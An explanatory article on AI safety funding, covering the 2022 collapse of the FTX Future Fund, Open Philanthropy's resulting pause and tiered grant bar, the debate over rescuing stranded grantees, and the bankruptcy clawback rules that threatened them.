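# The FTX Future Fund collapse and Good Ventures' 2024 exits: two funding shocks to AI safety

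## AI safety's funders before November 2022

AI safety is research, policy work and researcher training meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In the early 2020s much of its funding came from philanthropy, mostly from a handful of donors. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the FTX Future Fund closed within days. The fund had opened less than nine months earlier and was already one of the field's largest sources of grants. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, stopped funding work in several areas that it had supported or that people expected it to support.

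Most of these donors came to AI through effective altruism and the rationality community, two networks that share many members. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) traces it to a group of Oxford philosophers and reports its principle that all lives count equally, regardless of where people live or whether they have been born yet. Longtermists take the concern for future people furthest. They care above all about the long-run future, including preventing human extinction, which is how AI became one of the movement's causes alongside malaria nets. The rationality community is the network around the forum LessWrong, where much early writing on AI risk appeared.

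### Advice and consent at Open Philanthropy

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which finds and recommends grants but mostly does not pay them itself. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Before then, under the terms in GiveWell's *The Open Philanthropy Project* (2015), GiveWell's staff researched giving opportunities, and Good Ventures reviewed the research and decided whether to support them. Open Philanthropy later took over the research. Good Ventures still made the decisions, but it describes itself as having no full-time staff and relying on the recommendations of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.

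Suppose a research group wanted $300,000. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff investigated the idea and wrote up the case for it, and a favourable verdict from senior colleagues gave the grant conditional approval. Staff then emailed the group about logistics. Answering took about an hour for a simple grant, though a university or a foreign recipient could need several weeks to settle the details. Only after that did Open Philanthropy formally recommend the grant to an outside funding partner, usually Good Ventures. The partner did its own legal checks, made its own decision, and paid. Open Philanthropy warned applicants about this last step, telling them that it could not legally guarantee a grant. Open Philanthropy's *What "Open" means to us* (2021) lists the stages as investigation, conditional approval, formal approval, and evaluation and close. (The organisation took the name Coefficient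 Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving now has a "strong interest" stage before conditional approval, which some of its funds use routinely and others keep for large or complex grants.)

Programme officers, who ran each area, had some freedom within this. Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far* sets out a rule of thumb from the organisation's early years. Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, should understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grants by value. Up to 40 percent could go to grants they could imagine agreeing with if they knew more. The last 10 percent was "discretionary" and needed only basic checks for risks to the organisation.

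So the person whose foundation paid was also one of the two people whose agreement the officers had to anticipate. In ordinary times, Open Philanthropy's advice and Good Ventures' consent came together, and a grantee had little reason to distinguish them. But Open Philanthropy's staff judged whether a grant was a good use of money, while Good Ventures judged whether it wanted to pay for it. A donor can decline to pay for a recommended grant without disputing the recommendation, and the grant then goes unfunded unless somebody else steps in. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* mentions a wide range of donors and several entities that award grants, but Tuna and Moskovitz accounted for most of the grantmaking and also covered the operating costs.

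Even journalists who covered philanthropy lost track of who was paying. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* estimates the couple's giving at roughly $700 million a year by adding about $200 million from Good Ventures to $500 million from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures usually paid Open Philanthropy's grants, so the sum probably counts a good deal of money twice.

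### Two smaller funders

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In each funding round, several evaluators recommend how to divide a sum of money, and the donor pays based on their recommendations. SFF usually held two rounds a year in this period. Its public record of recommendations lists the donor, the project and the charity that receives the money on the project's behalf. Tallinn is no longer the only donor listed, as Moskovitz also appears in the 2026 round.

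The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, made smaller grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives their range as $5,000 to $200,000, for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The median grant was about $23,000, compared with $265,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and $216,000 for SFF's. Someone who wanted six months to learn the field would normally have applied to the LTFF. But the LTFF was only partly independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40 percent of its money in 2022.

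### The Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had decided at twenty to earn as much as he could to give it away. He was the main donor to the FTX Foundation, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. The foundation opened the Future Fund in late February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund*, its launch post, introduces a team of four: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, one of the Oxford philosophers behind effective altruism. Beckstead had previously worked on grants at Open Philanthropy. The team planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could manage $1 billion. It listed the safe development of AI first among its areas of interest, followed by reducing catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between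 great powers and effective altruism itself. In May, Beckstead told the Associated Press that about five people worked at the foundation. "It's a bit shoestring," he said (quoted in Beaty and Gamboa).

The team used its first year to test ways of giving money away quickly. A three-week open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69, or 4 percent. Most applicants got an answer within roughly two weeks, but about 12 percent, whose requests were complicated, late or large, waited longer. The fund was much more likely to accept applicants squarely within its areas of interest. Most of the promising applications came from people who already worked in those areas or belonged to the effective altruism community, and the team found few of the outside founders it had hoped for.

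The team thought regranting went better. The fund gave chosen individuals budgets to make grants on its behalf. According to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the team wanted people with good grant ideas that it would otherwise miss, and leaned towards those without easy access to funds. More than 100 regrantors received budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. One law student heard back within 24 hours, in time to turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity policy.

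In June 2022, FTX Future Fund staff published a full breakdown of the fund's commitments so far. The parts do not sum exactly to the total because of rounding.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Amount | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60, $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15, $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1, $5 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76, $20 million |

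AI received $20 million, about 15 percent of the money. The largest AI grant that the staff described was $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Smaller grants included $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research. The $20 million somewhat understates support for AI safety in the broad sense, because some of the general community-building grants that the fund filed under "Effective Altruism", its largest heading at $34 million, went to organisations that also served AI safety researchers.

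Forty-one of the 262 awards were for $500,000 or more and totaled $109 million. Another 119 were for less than $50,000 and totaled $2 million. The dollars lost when the fund closed were therefore mostly in a few dozen large awards, even though most of the people affected would be recipients of small ones.

Beckstead's team had expected other funders to pay for most of the best staff-chosen grants anyway, and thought experience had borne this out. But it said that most of the regrants were opportunities it would not have known about by default. More than half of the fund's AI money went through regrantors, compared with less than a quarter of its money overall. If the team was right, AI safety depended more than the fund's other causes on regranting, the channel that was hardest to replace. However, the team was judging its own programme after only a few months, and a project unknown to the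 Future Fund might still have reached the LTFF.

### What the published totals count

Press reports from late 2022 give several totals for the fund's giving, and they measure different things.

The $132 million is the June figure in the table. It includes both grants and investments, and counts money promised as well as money paid. In December 2022, Marcus Abramovitch calculated a nearly identical total of $132,745,920 in a comment on *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (ben.smith, 2022). The archived lists discussed there dated from the autumn, and ben.smith suspected they were incomplete.

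By 1 September the fund put its awards at $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported, but it is unclear whether that includes regrants. The crypto news digest ChainCatcher, in *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), interpreted the same official information as $160 million from staff plus $50 million from regrantors. In the June breakdown, the staff expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon. Adding that to $132 million gives $157 million, which favours a total of $160 million. For ChainCatcher's interpretation to be right, the staff's own commitments would have had to grow by about $60 million in ten weeks. That is possible given the fund's ambitions, but $160 million is the safer total.

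The $190 million covers more than the Future Fund. Beaty and Gamboa attribute it to the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits funded mostly by Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives. Inside Philanthropy credits "over $190 million" to the Future Fund alone but cites no source. The foundation had other programmes: EA Forum's *FTX Foundation* lists one for climate and another for global poverty, animal welfare and community outreach.

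In October 2022 the foundation said it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund, according to a Khaleej Times article. The article adds that it was unclear how much had reached recipients and how much was due in instalments. The $90 million may be lower than June's $132 million because it counts only money paid out, not money promised, but the foundation did not say so.

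The best estimate of the FTX Future Fund's AI safety funding is about $30 million. The fund's grants database shows roughly $32 million from February to August, and *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from December 2022, puts the figure at $30 million. The article also cites a *New York Times* total of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, of which $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models.

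That investment was a purchase of shares. Cryptonewz's *Google Invests in AI Company Anthropic Despite Ties to FTX Co-Founder* identifies the buyer as Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and calls it Anthropic's biggest investor at the time. Anthropic already had the cash, and Alameda had an asset it could later sell. A nonprofit halfway through a three-year grant was still waiting for money that only the donor could send. Adding the investment to the grants makes the loss to AI safety in November 2022 look more than fifteen times as large as the grants alone.

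### How much of the field's money this was

Inside Philanthropy reports, again without a source, that the Future Fund was expected to supply up to 40 percent of longtermist grants from effective altruists in 2022. The number is plausible. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*, a rough estimate from March 2022, starts from about $100 million a year of longtermist grants by Open Philanthropy and assumes that other donors add a fifth of that. A further $100 million from the Future Fund would be 45 percent of the new total. If Open Philanthropy had doubled its own longtermist giving, the Future Fund's share would have been about 31 percent.

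These are approximate 2022 amounts for AI safety alone, based on public grant records. The sums available in 2026 are far larger.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million |
| FTX Future Fund (February to August) | $32 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million |

Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund together provided about nine-tenths of the funding in the table. The Future Fund alone provided more than a quarter, in half a year of grants. The table excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and funding from universities and individual donors.

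Funding was different in 2021, chiefly because there was no Future Fund. In an estimate from that year cited by Inside Philanthropy, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours put giving to effective altruist causes at about $420 million a year, with 10 percent going to AI risk. That works out to roughly $42 million across all funders, a total small enough for a single gift to change it noticeably. Open Philanthropy made a five-year, $11 million grant in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and one anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field.

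The Future Fund had no reserve. When asked in October 2022 whether he had set up an endowment, Bankman-Fried said that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" and that he was not liquid enough for an endowment, according to Khaleej Times. Grantees who had been promised money for 2023 and 2024 were relying on FTX to stay in business.

The Future Fund's grantees then experienced a funding shock, a sudden change in the money available to a field that its grantees did not cause or expect. Such a shock may also be a natural experiment, an event that nobody designed as a test but that changes conditions for some groups and not others. Here, one could compare researchers who lost Future Fund money with similar researchers who never had any, using the second group to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the first group would have done if FTX had survived.

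## The loss of the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy's higher bar for grants

FTX collapsed in a little over a week in November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits after reports about the weak finances of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX could not pay them all because much of the money had gone to Alameda. It stopped most withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

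The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022) reports in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the journalist Teddy Schleifer posted their open letter to Twitter. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental doubts about the legitimacy of the business behind the fund. They thought there were likely "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The five signatories offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity only, because they no longer worked there. On 14 November Fortune still described the status of all the fund's grants as unclear. These included $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which advises donors.

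On the day of the resignations, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Karnofsky (2022), announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. The pause covered work on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, and he expected it to last about a month. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and would keep its existing promises. It would still make some grants, mostly urgent ones that seemed very likely to meet whatever standard it settled on. Others could still apply, but staff would leave most of their applications unread until the pause ended.

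Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records one large award of $5.16 million in the same month. Staff may well have agreed to it before FTX failed, because the formal award came at the end of a long process.

Open Philanthropy also opened a short application form for people who had lost Future Fund money and worked in its longtermist areas. Applicants attached what they had sent to the Future Fund instead of writing a new proposal. Staff said they would consider the benefits of stability and continuity but otherwise apply the same standard as to anyone else, and warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction. People who had received Future Fund money and wanted to set it aside in case they had to repay it could also apply. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky and became sole chief executive in 2023, credits the call for applications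 with finding strong projects across the portfolio, but does not give the number of grants or their total value (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*).

### Why one funder's failure raised another's standards

A funding bar is the lowest expected value for money at which a funder will make a grant. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy's grantmakers had general guidance on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject, but no precise bar.

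Suppose two funders with $100 million each share a field. They rank the available projects from best to worst and together pay for the top $200 million worth. If one funder disappears, the other can pay for only the top $100 million worth, so the worst project it accepts is a good deal better than the worst it accepted before. Some projects that would have received money a month earlier no longer do, even though the projects haven't changed.

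Berger gives a rule for how far the bar should move. Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes that returns are logarithmic. If a field receives F dollars, the good done is k × ln F for some constant k, and one more dollar adds k/F. Halving F therefore doubles the value of the next dollar.

Here F was all the money Open Philanthropy expected the field to receive in future. It had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, which Berger calls very wrong in hindsight. Removing that money cut expected funding by more than half, so the rule implied that the next dollar would do more than twice as much good. This helps explain why the reaction was so strong even though the Future Fund had made only about $32 million of AI safety grants. By this reckoning, most of the loss was money that nobody had yet promised to anyone.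 The multiple is only as reliable as the forecast and the logarithmic rule, neither of which Open Philanthropy had measured.

Meanwhile, Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value over 2022. Much of the loss came from the fall in Meta's share price. Karnofsky cautioned that Meta was a smaller part of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed, and that public estimates of their wealth left out money already in foundations, but he agreed that the fall was a reason to raise the bar for grants. The number of good applicants was also growing. Berger later estimated that the number of catastrophic-risk projects worth funding had been growing by around 50 percent a year.

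Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, a manor near Oxford, as a venue for workshops and conferences. Berger writes that the request came when FTX's huge commitments made resources look abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's bar. After the collapse, the grant would not have met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner, the charity Effective Ventures, to sell. Berger regrets the damage the "effective altruist castle" did to other people's reputations, but not that the grant later fell below the bar. He argues that if none of a funder's grants look worse after expected funding halves, the funder was too cautious beforehand.

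### How Open Philanthropy chose the cut-off

Open Philanthropy ended the pause around the turn of the year. Karnofsky (2023) announced this on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* and described how Open Philanthropy had arrived at a new bar for grants.

Each team lead first ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leads. The master list also included a number of grants by FTX-associated funders. Staff compared pairs of grants by asking which one Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one, and answered with a mixture of rough estimates and intuition. They split some grants into parts and ranked the parts separately, because the first $1 million to a project may do much more good than the next.

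This test can differ from ranking by impact per dollar. A large, exceptionally good grant might rank above a tiny one with slightly more impact per dollar, because the money left over from the tiny grant would probably go to something much worse. Karnofsky came to think that impact per dollar was the better criterion. He suspected that most rankers had used it anyway, because his instructions were vague.

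Staff could use the ranking to see which grants any given budget would have covered. To choose a budget, they asked how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year and still have its longtermist money last 20 to 50 years.

The calculation is the one a bank uses for a loan. Start with one unit of capital that earns a real return r each year, and spend a fixed amount s at the end of every year. After T years the capital would have grown to (1 + r)^T without any spending. The spending, together with the returns it would have earned, has removed s × ((1 + r)^T − 1)/r. The money runs out when the two are equal, which gives

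s = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T).

At a real return of 5 percent, spending down the capital over 20 years allows annual spending of 0.05/(1 − 0.377), or about 8 percent of the initial capital. Over 50 years, the figure is 0.05/(1 − 0.087), or about 5.5 percent. Karnofsky reported both results, and the other rows below use the same formula.

| Years until the money runs out | Share of initial capital spent each year | Spending per $1 billion |
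|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | $231 million |
| 10 | 13.0% | $130 million |
| 20 | 8.0% | $80 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $55 million |
| Never | 5.0% | $50 million |

Karnofsky considered the difference between 20 and 50 years fairly small, and in the formula it is. Cutting the horizon from 50 years to 20 raises annual spending by a little under half, whereas cutting it from 20 to 5 nearly triples it. Affordable spending is directly proportional to capital, so losing half the capital halves it at every horizon.

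The budget also depended on how much of Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist work. Staff assumed a share of 30 to 50 percent, compared with about 30 percent through the end of 2022.

They then divided the ranked grants into tiers, with the best in tier 1, and looked at the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They agreed, "with a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They also allowed tier 5 grants that took little time to investigate, on the understanding that Open Philanthropy might later stop funding at that level.

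About 40 percent of the longtermist money that Open Philanthropy had granted over the 18 months would have cleared the firm cut-off at tier 4, and about 70 percent the conditional cut-off at tier 5. Karnofsky's point estimate was the midpoint, 55 percent. The ranking had also included grants by FTX funders, but these percentages cover only Open Philanthropy's own. He stressed that the other 45 percent had not been bad grants and fell short only because the bar had risen.

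A reader of *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* tried to reconstruct the list from Open Philanthropy's public database and counted 142 grants worth about $235 million. If that total is right, grants in tier 4 and better would come to $94 million, those in tier 5 to about $70 million, and those in lower tiers to another $70 million.

The number of grantees that fell below the bar is much harder to determine. The ten largest grants on the reader's list came to $129 million, or 55 percent of the money, so in the most extreme case those ten could all have passed and the other 132 failed. Alternatively, most of the small grants may have passed and a few very large ones failed. Another reader asked whether the higher bar had affected individuals and organisations equally, but Karnofsky's percentages don't show this.

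### A budget with room to spare

Karnofsky wrote that, in principle, a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every grant it might ever make and reject any that falls below the worst it would otherwise fund. He had tried this and seen others try, but the results never persuaded him to depart from less formal judgement. Asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before, he had no answer. Longtermist grants were ranked instead, in large part because such numbers are hard to estimate. Berger's figure of more than double, published 14 months later, comes from the logarithmic rule and does not measure how much better the marginal longtermist grant had become.

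Open Philanthropy worked from a cautious budget. According to Karnofsky, longtermist spending under the new bar could roughly double before it was on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years. The 20-year pace is 8 percent of the capital a year, so spending would have started at around 4 percent. At the 5 percent return in his example, the capital would never run out at that rate. Open Philanthropy was poorer than a year earlier, but it was turning projects away in early 2023 mainly to save for later ones, which it expected to increase in number faster than its capital would grow over the next few years.

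Several readers thought this made little sense for AI. Forecasts of the arrival of transformative AI had been moving earlier, and one reader asked why Open Philanthropy was not considering a plan to spend its AI money within 5 to 10 years. Another said that if such systems were 20 years away, a slow stream of alignment grants lasting 50 years was a mistake.

Open Philanthropy replied that even a median forecast well under 20 years would not obviously justify spending everything by then. A funder might want a reserve for a "crunch time", when powerful AI was close and it was clearer what would help. There might also be a 10 to 25 percent chance that powerful AI would take much longer, leaving a foundation that had spent everything with no money for the remaining years. Finally, after looking over the ranking, Open Philanthropy did not think there were enough good grants at a lower bar to support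 faster spending.

The last reason seems to have merited the most weight in early 2023, because it rested on actual applications. The reserve argument has a weakness that Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, later pointed out in effect. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in 2026, argues that organisations need time to hire, expand and make plans, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. A funder that saves money for a crunch cannot use it later to replace the years a research group needs to become good at its work.

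### Whether to rescue the stranded projects

The argument over the Future Fund's own grantees had begun within hours of the November announcement. Replying to Karnofsky, a reader named Jakob urged Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the next year or so. Open Philanthropy had long held that a shortage of good projects ready for funding limited its longtermist grants. Jakob argued that there were now plenty, with teams in place and work under way, and that people Open Philanthropy trusted had already vetted them. Supporting them until they found other donors therefore looked like a bargain to him. He also wanted Open Philanthropy to act as an "insurer of last resort", because future founders would be watching how the community treated people who had taken risks.

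James Ozden disagreed. The Future Fund had judged its applicants when money was plentiful, so its approval did not show that they deserved money now that it was scarce. It was also unclear whether other donors would step in. With technology shares down and a recession likely, bridge funding might have to last one to three years, and grantees might still have no new donor at the end. Ozden thought effective altruists in particular should accept that some charities ought to close. He preferred exit grants, which give grantees time to adjust before support ends, and thought three months' money would let people find other work.

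A third reader, MichaelDickens, agreed with both Jakob and Ozden, and their positions are indeed compatible. In the example with two funders, the remaining funder now has to turn away projects better than any it used to reject, as Jakob said, and it still cannot afford them all, as Ozden said.

They differ over how long the shortage would last. Jakob argued in a second comment that a funder who can predict that its bar will fall should lower it now, since otherwise it rejects good projects this year and pays for worse ones later. Its best forecast of the future bar should therefore be roughly the present one, which mathematicians call the martingale property. An unexpected loss still raises the bar, but only as far as the funder expects it to stay up. Denkenberger, another reader, thought that if effective altruism was going to keep producing or recruiting billionaires, it could justify spending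 at the 2022 rate or more even without FTX.

Karnofsky expected opportunities to grow faster than capital, which suggests the bar would stay high or rise further. Denkenberger's guess about the supply of money has proved more accurate, since Coefficient Giving was on track in 2026 to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in one year. But almost nobody could have counted on that in November 2022, and a rescue that depended on it would have risked money that other applicants could have received.

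By March 2024, Open Philanthropy's assets had recovered about half of their losses, but Berger reported a decision to keep the higher bar for catastrophic-risk grants. He wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some grantmaking in the FTX era. His concern was how grantmakers behave when money is plentiful, so a change in share prices would not have reversed the decision.

Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to end funding for more grantees than usual after raising the bar, and said it generally tried to give them time to plan. The Center for AI Safety, which had received the $5.16 million in November 2022, got an exit grant of $1,866,559 in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy. The grant record includes no reason for the exit, so it is unclear whether the higher bar was responsible. Five months later, Berger listed the center's public statement on the risk of extinction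 from AI among the notable achievements of Open Philanthropy's grantees.

Will Aldred asked whether Open Philanthropy should move some of its global health funds to longtermist work, since FTX's failure had reduced that work's share of total funding. Readers were almost evenly split, and the proposal had an agreement score of minus one after 50 votes. Jack Lewars replied that he understood Open Philanthropy to hold all its programmes to a common standard, and he doubted that FTX's projects would do much better by that standard than the charities GiveWell recommended.

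In its own review, Open Philanthropy came closer to Aldred's view, concluding that the case for spending more on catastrophic risks had become stronger, provided that staff could find good enough grants. The Future Fund's collapse was one reason, along with the fall in assets and the rapid progress of AI. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its catastrophic-risk spending over a few years. It also cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year.

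Berger argues that scarcity should hurt global health more because grants there cluster near the bar, so a small rise excludes many of them. Catastrophic-risk grants range from far above the bar to far below it. The tier exercise is in slight tension with this, since about 30 percent of the longtermist money fell in tier 5 alone, but one cannot tell whether that counts as a cluster without knowing how wide the tier was.

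### The unpublished tiers

Karnofsky could say little publicly about where the bar was, because he had defined it by comparison with particular grants. "Tier 4" meant something only to grantmakers who knew a few tier 4 grants, so some readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the whole list.

The fullest case for publication came from someone at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. GiveWell was open about which global health programmes met its bar and why, so founders in that field knew what a new charity had to beat, while founders in biosecurity could see only which groups Open Philanthropy had funded. They couldn't easily tell how much a decision had depended on the project's expected results and how much on trust in the people running it, which made them hesitate. Publication might also help other donors, who could look through the lower tiers for projects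 they valued more than Open Philanthropy did. The same person had once criticised the Long-Term Future Fund for neglecting policy work, and other funders had then looked into the area. That criticism was possible only because the fund's grants and evaluations were public.

Opponents expected readers to take a grant's tier as a rating of the whole organisation, which would divide the effective altruism community into first-class and second-class members. Staff had also compiled the ranking quickly and for one purpose, and they had little reason to distinguish carefully between tiers 1 and 2, since both would get money anyway. One commenter suggested treating every tier as uncertain by one step in either direction, but this would blur the line between tiers 4 and 5 that applicants cared about.

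One possible compromise was to publish tiers only for grantees who volunteered. People from Rethink Priorities, a research group, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, said they would be happy to have their tiers published, whether good or bad. Someone from the Atlas Fellowship offered too, then withdrew because they no longer trusted the community to interpret the numbers. Another commenter, presumably joking, offered to opt in "only if the tier is pretty good". The flaw in voluntary disclosure is that once the well-ranked grantees have published, everyone can guess how the rest ranked. Contacting the 100 or so grantees, and hearing appeals from those who disliked their rank, would also have taken up senior staff time.

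Telling each grantee its own tier in private avoids most of these problems, and several people on both sides favoured it. One commenter understood that Open Philanthropy was not doing even this. A charity deciding whether to hire in early 2023 could have used this information, because Open Philanthropy had warned its own staff that it might later stop making tier 5 grants.

### Open Philanthropy's AI spending from 2022 to 2025

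Despite the higher bar, Karnofsky forecast that total longtermist spending would be "flat or up in the coming years", because so many good projects now lacked another funder. The forecast covered biosecurity and community building as well as AI. The available figures for AI come from different sources and cover different things.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $73 million | AI safety grants in public records |
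| 2023 | No separate AI total | Grants for all catastrophic risks had not "increased much yet" |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, with $46 million for technical safety alone |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same areas, with $157 million for technical safety alone |

The description of 2023 comes from Berger, and the broad totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Coefficient Giving. The amounts for technical safety are in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The difference between $73 million in the first row and $168 million in the third is not a reliable measure of growth, because the later total includes fieldbuilding that the earlier one may leave out. The 2024 and 2025 figures are comparable, and between those years spending doubled in the broad category and more than tripled in technical safety.

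Karnofsky's forecast was therefore right, but spending in 2023 was at the flat end of what he predicted. Open Philanthropy's flat spending did not make up for the loss of the Future Fund. If its AI grants stayed near their 2022 level, any money it gave to stranded Future Fund grantees would otherwise have gone to other applicants. AI grants might have risen while biosecurity grants fell, but Berger describes the year's expansion as "more about staffing than funding".

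Staffing had been a problem for some time. Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled. In 2024 it searched for a senior outsider to run its technical AI safety grants but found no one, and Peter Favaloro, already on the staff, took over late in the year. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, puts technical safety commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million and says the pace was too slow. He blames difficulty with senior hiring and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and admits that Open Philanthropy did not adjust quickly enough as better AI models made the research more productive.

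Those reasons suggest that the higher bar after FTX's collapse only partly explains what held back AI safety spending. Disappointment with past grants is at least partly a matter of the bar, but a shortage of grantmakers is a separate constraint that would have slowed spending even if FTX had survived. Karnofsky's budget had left room for spending to double, but for about two years Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to spend that much.

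In early 2025 Favaloro's team invited proposals for technical research and expected to award at least $40 million, possibly much more. By the end of the year Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, had made more than 200 technical safety grants worth $157 million. An earlier analysis, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, had extrapolated linearly from past grants and predicted $105 million for the whole AI programme in 2025, about a third less than the technical grants alone.

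## Grantees who lost promised money or were asked to return it

When the Future Fund failed, some grantees never received money it had promised them. Others already had their money but might have to give it back, because FTX's new managers were collecting assets to repay customers and other creditors.

Building a Stronger Future, a foundation that Bankman-Fried ran with his brother Gabe, had promised the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica $5 million over three years. ProPublica had received $1.6 million when FTX failed, and Fortune reported that the instalments expected in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. In December 2022, ProPublica announced that it would also return the $1.6 million, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*, which would leave it with none of the promised money.

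Grantees still waiting for money had one legal route to it, which was to file a claim as a creditor. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that anyone with a binding grant agreement might be an unsecured creditor, someone who is owed money but holds no collateral. The counsel warned that there might be nothing left for unsecured creditors. By 2024 FTX's managers expected to pay general unsecured creditors more than in full, so a claim based on an enforceable agreement may have been worth filing, although the money would have come two years too late for a researcher who needed it for rent in January 2023.

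### How clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, its assets form an estate for the benefit of its creditors. US law lets the estate recover some of the money the company paid out before it failed, a process called clawback. John J. Ray III, who replaced Bankman-Fried as FTX's chief executive, ran the estate's clawback effort with the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. They could seek money back on two main legal grounds, preferences and fraudulent transfers.

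A preference is a payment that puts one creditor ahead of the others. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2016), the estate can undo a payment to a creditor for an existing debt if the company made it while insolvent and within the 90 days before filing for bankruptcy. The period is a year for insiders, as Cooley's *Bankruptcy Preferences FAQ* explains. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so the 90 days began in mid-August.

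This rule does not fit gifts well. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 58. Avoidance Powers*, a preference must involve a creditor and therefore a credit transaction, and a donor who gives money without having promised it is not repaying anyone. The estate would have a better case if FTX had signed a binding agreement and later paid an instalment under it.

Open Philanthropy's counsel told people who had received FTX money since about 11 August that the estate would probably ask for some or all of it back. A reader replied that other lawyers had called preference claims against Future Fund grantees "very unlikely" to apply. Another reader pointed out that both could be right, because a demand letter costs little and the estate's lawyers might send one even if they expected to lose in court.

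The rule on fraudulent transfers was more dangerous for charities. It covers payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy, which includes every grant the Future Fund paid. Despite the rule's name, the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* does not require the estate to prove fraud. The estate can show either that the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for the money and was insolvent when it paid, or met one of a few similar conditions.

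Suppose FTX already owed its customers more than it had when it paid a research group $100,000 in May 2022. The group knew nothing about FTX's finances and did the research it had promised. FTX's creditors were still $100,000 worse off, because FTX had received nothing in return that they could share. The test compares what the company paid out with what it received, so the group's honesty makes no difference.

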